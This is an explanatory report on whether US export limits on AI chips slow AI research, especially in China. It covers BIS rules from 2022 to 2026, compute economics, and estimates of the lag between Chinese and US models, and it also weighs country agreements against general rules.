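# Do limits on AI chip exports slow AI research, and are country-by-country agreements more burdensome than a single rule?

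## What do the US chip limits cover, and what is in dispute?

The United States restricts exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, meaning the most powerful processors for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and handles requests for permission. BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, aimed at China, in October 2022. It has since made several changes to which countries, companies and uses the controls cover, most recently in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

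There are two disputes about these controls. The first is whether they slow AI research and the movement of researchers, in China and elsewhere. The second is whether negotiating separate terms with each country is more burdensome to administer than one general rule.

### How the rules measure computing power

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, by doing a vast number of calculations on data. Running a model means using the finished weights to produce answers. Both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and AI chips do huge numbers of these at the same time. Compute is the computing power available for training, testing and running models. An organisation can get compute by buying chips or by using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, which is called remote access.

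US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

TPP adds up across chips, so BIS can set thresholds for whole data centres. The November 2026 rule, for example, applies where a data centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a conversion by the news site TechCrunch that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports an earlier White House estimate of roughly 1,700 advanced chips for 26.9 million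 TPP, which is nearly the same rate.

Instead of TPP, analysts often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same compute. A data centre with 12 million TPP has about 750 H100-equivalents. TPP measures peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, which matters a good deal in practice. For example, Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) therefore sets separate ceilings on TPP and memory speed for the chips that companies may apply to sell to China.

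### How a licence works

In October 2022, BIS added certain high-performance chips, and computers that contain them, to its list of controlled goods (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). A company that wants to ship a listed chip must establish where it is going, who will use it and for what. Depending on the answers, the company may need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. The company applies, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies. Across all kinds of goods, applications took an average of 38 days in 2023, according to *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an explainer from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre.

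How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on its review policy. BIS may apply a presumption of approval, granting the licence unless it finds a reason not to, or a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing the list of goods. It can also waive the application, either through a licence exception, which covers a whole class of shipments, or by naming a validated end user, a buyer approved in advance that needs no separate licence for each purchase.

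The US applies its strictest rules to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. The Vanguard USA reported that the group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Since October 2023 the rules have also covered shipments to third countries for companies with headquarters in China or Macau, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in Malaysia. Reselling the chips also requires permission. Much of the later rule-making aims to prevent diversion, which is the passing of chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one.

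The October 2023 wording did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the agency's regulations did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule is a response to this gap.

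### Why US rules reach chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. US law reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even if a foreign company makes a product entirely abroad and it never enters the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the product need only be based on a US design, or made with US design software or US-designed manufacturing equipment. Since nearly all advanced chip production depends on American tools at some stage, the rule gives BIS authority over most of the world's supply.

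US export controls can apply to goods made outside the United States. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components derived from US technology, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bosch sold about $72 million worth of these products to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without US licences. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, which BIS announced in its *News and Updates*. The products were not AI chips, but BIS extended the same kind of jurisdiction to foreign-made AI chips in October 2022.

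### The rules since 2022

The broadest rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration presented in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The newest, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (November 2026), is an interim final rule, which means it is already in force while BIS collects public comments. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises it in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

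| Date | What changed | Account |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. | BIS |
| October 2023 | BIS extended the controls to shipments anywhere for companies with headquarters in China or Macau. | National Law Review |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set licence requirements worldwide, with terms that varied by country tier. | BIS |
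| May 2025 | BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told its officials not to enforce it. | BIS |
| January 2026 | BIS moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. | BIS |
| November 2026 | BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted remote access and added licence requirements for several named countries. | Holland & Knight |

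In May 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and stopped enforcing it. The United States Studies Centre dates the formal rescission to that month, as did much of the press at the time, but Miller & Chevalier pointed out in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. For 18 months, the written rules were much broader than those BIS enforced, and companies had to plan for a replacement without knowing what it would contain.

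Official notices now use "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier ones called AI, and BIS has put the new term into older notices on its website. For example, a May 2025 statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, now refers on the site to American "SI technology", but Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quoted the same sentence at the time with "AI".

### The official aims and the main objection

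BIS has given three aims for the controls. In October 2022 it stressed national security, arguing that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. The second aim, preventing diversion, became more prominent as chips flowed to third countries, and it is the stated purpose of much of the November 2026 rule. The third is to keep a lead. When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. According to the United States Studies Centre, the worry was that places with plentiful capital and energy, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might draw that infrastructure away.

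The main objection is that the limits may damage the US position more than they protect it. American companies lose foreign sales that would help fund the next generation of chips. Buyers who face refusals or long waits may turn to Chinese suppliers, and friendly governments may resent a low ranking. Ned Finkle, a vice-president of Nvidia, argued in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome because it sells the chips, but in May 2025 BIS itself said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

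Four months earlier, under the previous administration, the same agency had announced that rule with an assurance from the Commerce Secretary that the controls would not stifle innovation. Neither announcement contains an estimate of the effect on research or the cost of compliance, so the change of position is evidence of little beyond a change of policy. Both administrations want a US lead, but they disagree about whether withholding chips or selling them serves that goal better. Kessler defended the January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales to China by arguing that the sales would strengthen American technology.

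### The question about research

The first question is whether the limits reduce or delay AI research compared with what would have happened without them. Growth in research alone does not settle this, because a country's researchers can publish more each year and still be behind where they would have been with unrestricted access to chips.

The answer may also depend on the kind of research:

- Frontier model training: building the most capable general-purpose models, in single runs that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months.
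- Experiments on methods: testing new model designs and training techniques, usually in many smaller runs, some of which fit on older chips.
- University research: work by academics and students, who tend to have modest amounts of compute and for whom budgets may bind well before export rules do.
- Applied work: adapting existing models to a task such as medical imaging or translation, which often starts from a model that someone else has already trained.

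A threshold of 750 H100s is much smaller than a frontier training cluster but far more than a typical university department has. A rule with this threshold could therefore obstruct a Chinese company's largest training run without affecting a professor's experiments. Evidence about the rule's effect on one kind of research doesn't by itself show its effect on another.

Where research slows matters as much as what kind of research slows. Some supporters of the controls would count slower research in China as a success, at least where the research has military uses. Slower research in Brazil or India would be a side effect that hardly anyone in Washington claims to want. Slower research in one country may not slow the field as a whole, because a chip that does not go to China may go to someone else. The January 2026 policy is based on the same assumption, since BIS requires exporters to show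 that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. If supply is that tight, the limits may mostly move compute from one group of researchers to another. But published methods cross borders easily, and researchers everywhere lose something if Chinese laboratories discover or publish less.

US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a foreign researcher can work with certain technology, even if no chip leaves the building. Researchers may also move simply because the compute they need is elsewhere.

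### The question about burden

The dispute over how to administer the limits sharpened when the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump admin officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules*, reported that its replacement would probably rely on direct negotiations with countries instead of blanket restrictions. A country agreement is an arrangement between two governments that sets the terms on which one country may buy US AI chips. A general rule sets terms in advance for all countries, or for whole groups of them. The question is which approach takes more staff time and money to operate and causes more delay. This comparison excludes the value of sales that the government refuses, because that loss results from how strict the policy is, and either approach can be strict or lenient.

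Four groups bear the burden, and they do different work:

- US agencies write the rules, negotiate terms, review applications and investigate violations.
- Sellers, including chipmakers and server companies, classify their products, screen customers, apply for licences and keep records.
- Buyers, such as data centre operators, disclose their owners and customers, meet security conditions and wait for delivery.
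- Foreign governments negotiate, give assurances and may have to police the chips once they arrive.

An arrangement can burden one group less than another. In July 2026, for example, BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without licences, which spares sellers and approved buyers from filing repeated applications. But the approval followed a framework that the US and Emirati governments had signed 14 months earlier, in which the Emirates also committed to matching investments in the United States.

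The two approaches also rarely exist separately. The United States Studies Centre listed a strict worldwide rule with opt-outs for individual countries among the possible successors to the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule partly resembles this. It requires licences for AI chips going to the Emirates but, as Holland & Knight note, exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Such an agreement is an exception to a general rule, and its ongoing burden adds to that of the rule itself.

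## How does AI research use chips, and where would a shortage slow it?

A chip shortage affects some stages of AI research much more than others. The overall effect on a laboratory depends largely on how well its researchers can make up for missing compute. Economists have tried to measure this, with little success.

### From first experiment to finished product

Work on a new model usually starts with small experiments. Researchers train two small models that differ in one respect, such as their design or their mix of training data, and compare the results. Each run may need only a few chips for hours or days.

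Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Researchers therefore run scaling tests, in which they train a series of progressively larger models, plot performance against compute, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The better this extrapolation works, the less compute they need. In an example from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a laboratory that can rely on runs a thousandth of full size can do 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size run.

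The final training run needs the most chips at once, and those chips need fast connections because they constantly exchange results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Even at the low end of both ranges, the same work would take 750 H100s (roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule) about 13 years.

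Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. Researchers first train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a problem, and researchers train it to produce more of the kind that pass a check. Much of this stage consists of running the model, which depends heavily on a chip's memory speed as well as its peak arithmetic speed.

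Researchers also test models throughout the process. A short set of questions takes little compute, but a test in which the model works on a software project for hours takes far more. Finally, the company runs the finished model for its users. This can take a great deal of compute in total, but conversations are independent, so the company can spread them over several data centres.

Few laboratories publish how much computing each stage uses. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the H100 hours used for the institute's Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

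| Stage | H100-hours | Share used for experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the main training run) | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

The total leaves out 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate training data. For an earlier set of models, the share for experiments and failed runs was about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional stages, since each needs its own round of experiments.

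With 750 H100s running continuously, the institute could have completed the larger model's final pretraining run in about two months and the whole project in about 15 months. An organisation below the threshold can therefore still build a mid-sized model, though it would be slow to test alternatives.

### How leading laboratories divide their compute

Commercial laboratories also spend most of their compute on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) attribute only about $500 million of the $5 billion to the final runs of released models. Roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending went to experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research,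 26% to serving users and 7% to final runs.

These estimates rest on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of that year. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. They are also old now, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

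Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

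More recent figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of this, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and gives most of it to research and training, even though it says customers want more than it can supply. This suggests that a company short of chips may turn away sales before it cuts research. Such a company could also run fewer experiments to save compute for its final training run, at the risk of choosing a worse design. Outsiders might not notice any delay until a later model turned out weaker than it could have been.

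### How much output does a laboratory lose?

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu use two inputs, research compute (K) and researchers' labour (L):

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, and γ is the weight of compute in it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is well above 1, researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. When σ is close to 0, the laboratory needs the two inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so researchers without compute have little to do. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ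 × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose a laboratory loses half its compute and keeps all its staff. Compute and staff both start at 1, so output does too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute at 59% to 75% of research spending at leading laboratories. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly equal its weight, so two-thirds is a reasonable weight for compute.

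If σ is 2.58, ρ is about 0.61. Raising half of the compute, 0.5, to that power gives 0.65. The weighted sum of the two inputs is 2/3 × 0.65 + 1/3, or 0.77. Raising this sum to the power 1/ρ gives an output of 0.65, so the laboratory loses 35% of its research effort. If σ is only 0.1, the same steps give a loss of 48%.

The table shows how much output remains in this case and two others, one with a deeper cut and one with a lower weight for compute. The lower weight is typical of research and development in general, where labour makes up around 70% of spending, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

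| Elasticity (σ) | Compute halved, weight 2/3 | Compute cut by 90%, weight 2/3 | Compute halved, weight 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 65% | 32% | 84% |
| 1 | 63% | 22% | 81% |
| 0.1 (hard to substitute) | 52% | 10% | 57% |

Halving the compute supply does serious damage to a laboratory that spends most of its money on compute, however easily its researchers can turn to work that needs little of it. That ease of substitution, or elasticity, matters more when cuts are deep and for groups that spend most of their money on people. With half its compute, such a group might lose a sixth of its output if its researchers can turn to other work, or more than two-fifths if they can't.

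A chip shortage may slow progress less than it reduces research effort, since some of the lost experiments would have duplicated others or tested weaker ideas. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical paper on agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, which implies that halving compute would slow progress by 29%. This assumption was chosen to calibrate the paper's model, not estimated from data.

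The effect also depends on whether the limits cut compute once or keep it growing more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how compute affects the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people need for them. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A single halving of compute followed by normal growth would do less harm. A laboratory whose compute doubles every year would fall about a year behind, but no further.

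The model makes the strong assumption that compute is the only input into better methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at different sizes. The length of tasks these AI models could complete rose fairly steadily with training compute, as predicted. This supports a link between the size of a training run and what an AI model can do, but it does not show how much compute researchers need to discover new methods.

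The line between compute and labour is also becoming less clear, because AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A laboratory that loses chips now loses some of its labour too, so an example with unchanged staff probably understates the loss.

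### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu made the main attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. They then examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed with their relative price.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, this looks like a strong response to price and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means compute and researchers substitute easily for each other.

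Whitfill and Wu's second version accounts for the growth of the largest models, which makes each test more expensive if researchers need to test ideas at close to full size. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that the two inputs can hardly substitute for each other.

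The second version implies that if export limits halve a laboratory's research compute, it can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and improve its methods at the same pace, provided it also halves the size of its largest model. If it tries to match the size of its competitors' models instead, it can run only half as many experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute at every company. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the result badly wrong. Between two sets of Allen Institute models, the compute used for experiments and failed runs rose from about the same as for final runs to more than four times as much. The first estimate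 is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89.

No later work has produced a better figure. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are hard to substitute for one another but does not estimate how hard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that it is "not publicly established" how far compute holds back frontier research.

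Most of this literature covers the reverse of an export limit, a case in which AI greatly increases the supply of research labour while compute stays the same. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. One reader objected that the ratio of compute to labour had already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed, in a reply on the forum LessWrong, that this counts against a low elasticity for raw compute. But he thought the objection was weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, so the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions remains open.

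### What researchers say holds them back

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in June and July 2022 about what limits their work. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports that participants were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute. University and company researchers gave largely similar answers.

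The researchers who already used the most compute were the ones who most wanted more, according to a passage from the CSET study in Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*. This is consistent with some stages of research needing more compute than others. Someone who trains large models can always use extra chips to run another experiment, but someone who works with small models may have little use for another thousand.

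The survey predates both BIS's October 2022 controls and the release of ChatGPT, and laboratories now use many times more compute. The participants also worked in a country where anyone with enough money could buy the best chips. Even if they considered talent the main constraint in those conditions, they might not have been able to do without half their compute.

There is little newer evidence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what might prevent AI from doing research by itself. Participants in five interviews named the quality or quantity of data as a constraint, and one called human time "a very key constraint on progress". Some also raised access to compute, partly because they feared that a few companies would dominate the market. These answers are about future automated research, so they don't directly update the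 2022 survey.

Company spending gives a different impression from the survey. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, but it is hard to explain unless the company expects a large benefit from more chips. The survey and the spending are compatible if talent limits most researchers and compute limits the few laboratories that train the largest models.

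### Can efficiency make up for a shortage?

Some people argue that scarcity does less harm than these calculations suggest because it pushes researchers to find more efficient methods. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which became known for getting strong results from relatively little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments and a shift to approaches that need less compute. Efficiency gains can also build on one another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs.

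Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a laboratory with half its former compute could match its earlier results in less than eight months.

But its competitors would also become more efficient during those months. To make up for the shortage, the laboratory would have to improve faster than it would have with a full supply of chips. If efficiency normally triples in a year, the laboratory would need a sixfold gain to offset a halving of its compute within that year. If competitors' compute also triples every year while the laboratory's grows by only 73%, the laboratory would need a 5.2-fold gain in efficiency every year to stop the gap from widening.

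Scarcity would therefore have to improve efficiency a great deal, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Even laboratories with plenty of chips have a strong incentive to save compute, since it is one of their largest costs. Researchers need to run experiments to find efficient methods, and they can run fewer during a shortage. Past estimates of efficiency also come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the apparent gains may have depended on that growth.

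Many efficiency gains may also be greatest in large models. For pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. A laboratory limited to small runs would then benefit less from the same discoveries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that efficient small-scale methods may be no substitute for compute in some work, such as checking a company's claims about its largest model.

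Copying other laboratories' work is probably a more dependable way to save compute than discovering new methods. A laboratory that is behind can read published work or train its model on a better model's answers, and skip many experiments that the leader had to run. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies that do this should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern. Copying can reduce what a follower loses in a chip shortage, but it helps less if a laboratory is trying to make discoveries first.

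Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would give similar research teams different amounts of compute at random and compare the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The experiment would give better evidence than the managers' guesses, but checking whether the improvements also work in the largest models would take enough compute for a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

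## Have the limits slowed AI research in China?

The limits have probably slowed the training of China's largest models, but it is hard to say by how much. Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their US rivals, and most estimates from 2026 put their best models four to eight months behind. But the laboratories also have less money, and the Chinese government has held back hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

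### How large is the compute shortage?

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, blames the shortage on both the export limits and a lack of capital. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the Chinese technology company Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American data centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On those budgets, Alibaba could not match Microsoft's purchases even if the United States dropped every export limit.

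Some Chinese companies have more money than they can spend on good chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In autumn 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The cards are weak enough to comply with the export rules, and their total list price was more than $35 billion. The three companies would presumably have spent much of that on better chips if they could have.

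Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. This figure comes from one anonymous source, and the price reflects Chinese import restrictions as well as American export limits. But few buyers would pay so much if they could easily do the same work on Chinese chips.

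Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, expected to produce 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Chan. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a closely related chip, the 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. If the 950PR is equally fast, Huawei's planned output would supply about 380,000 H100-equivalents. This is a large amount of compute, but all of China's laboratories and internet companies have to share it with other buyers.

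Estimates of each country's total compute are less reliable. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that the United States could soon have 80% of the world's computing power. He did not explain how he got that figure or say when it would be reached, according to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually measure the gap between US and Chinese models by how long ago the best US model matched the best Chinese model's current score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

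CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026. CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI converts capability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and the strongest US model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of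 the time.

DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. This differs from CAISI's estimate mostly because the two used different benchmarks. On one mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%, but on an unpublished software test they scored 78% and 44%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers cannot easily train for an unpublished test. This holds even though CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer.

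Three months later, the gap seemed almost gone. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning the developer publishes the finished weights for anyone to download and run. It beat the leading US models in a test of web page design, and according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it had all but erased the US lead. Business Today (2026) reported that even before K3, Stanford University's AI Index had described the gap as "effectively closed", with a US lead of 2.7% in March.

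A small difference in scores can still amount to a lag of several months, and estimates of the lag depend on which scores are used. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared K3 with earlier US models on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. The second estimate was preliminary because few of the results that Epoch AI normally uses were available so soon after the announcement.

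K3 was also much weaker in computer security, an area that matters to supporters of the controls. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the strongest US models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the strongest US models turned about 20 into attacks that gave full control over what the targeted program ran, while K3 turned none into such attacks.

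UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also estimated the general gap. It found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

By late November, the US lead had widened again. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, which lowered Chinese scores slightly, but new US models account for part of the difference. Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The outlet's own forecast of a gap of up to nine months is a guess about the effect of recent events.

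| Period | Chinese models | Estimated lag | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Best available at each date | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
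| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |

Some of the movement in these figures comes from the timing of releases. Laboratories release models every few months, so the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Laboratories may also finish models long before releasing them. scaling01 estimated that K3 was well below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but not released generally, and that Chinese models would not reach that level until about March 2027.

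### Delayed models

In late November 2026, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese companies, citing anonymous sources. According to the report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, that month but was behind schedule. One source attributed part of the delay to American efforts to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. In September, Anthropic had said it found nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation, and it named Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies responsible.

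The November 2026 rule is unlikely to have caused Z.ai to miss its original release date, since the rule had only just taken effect. But the same source said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

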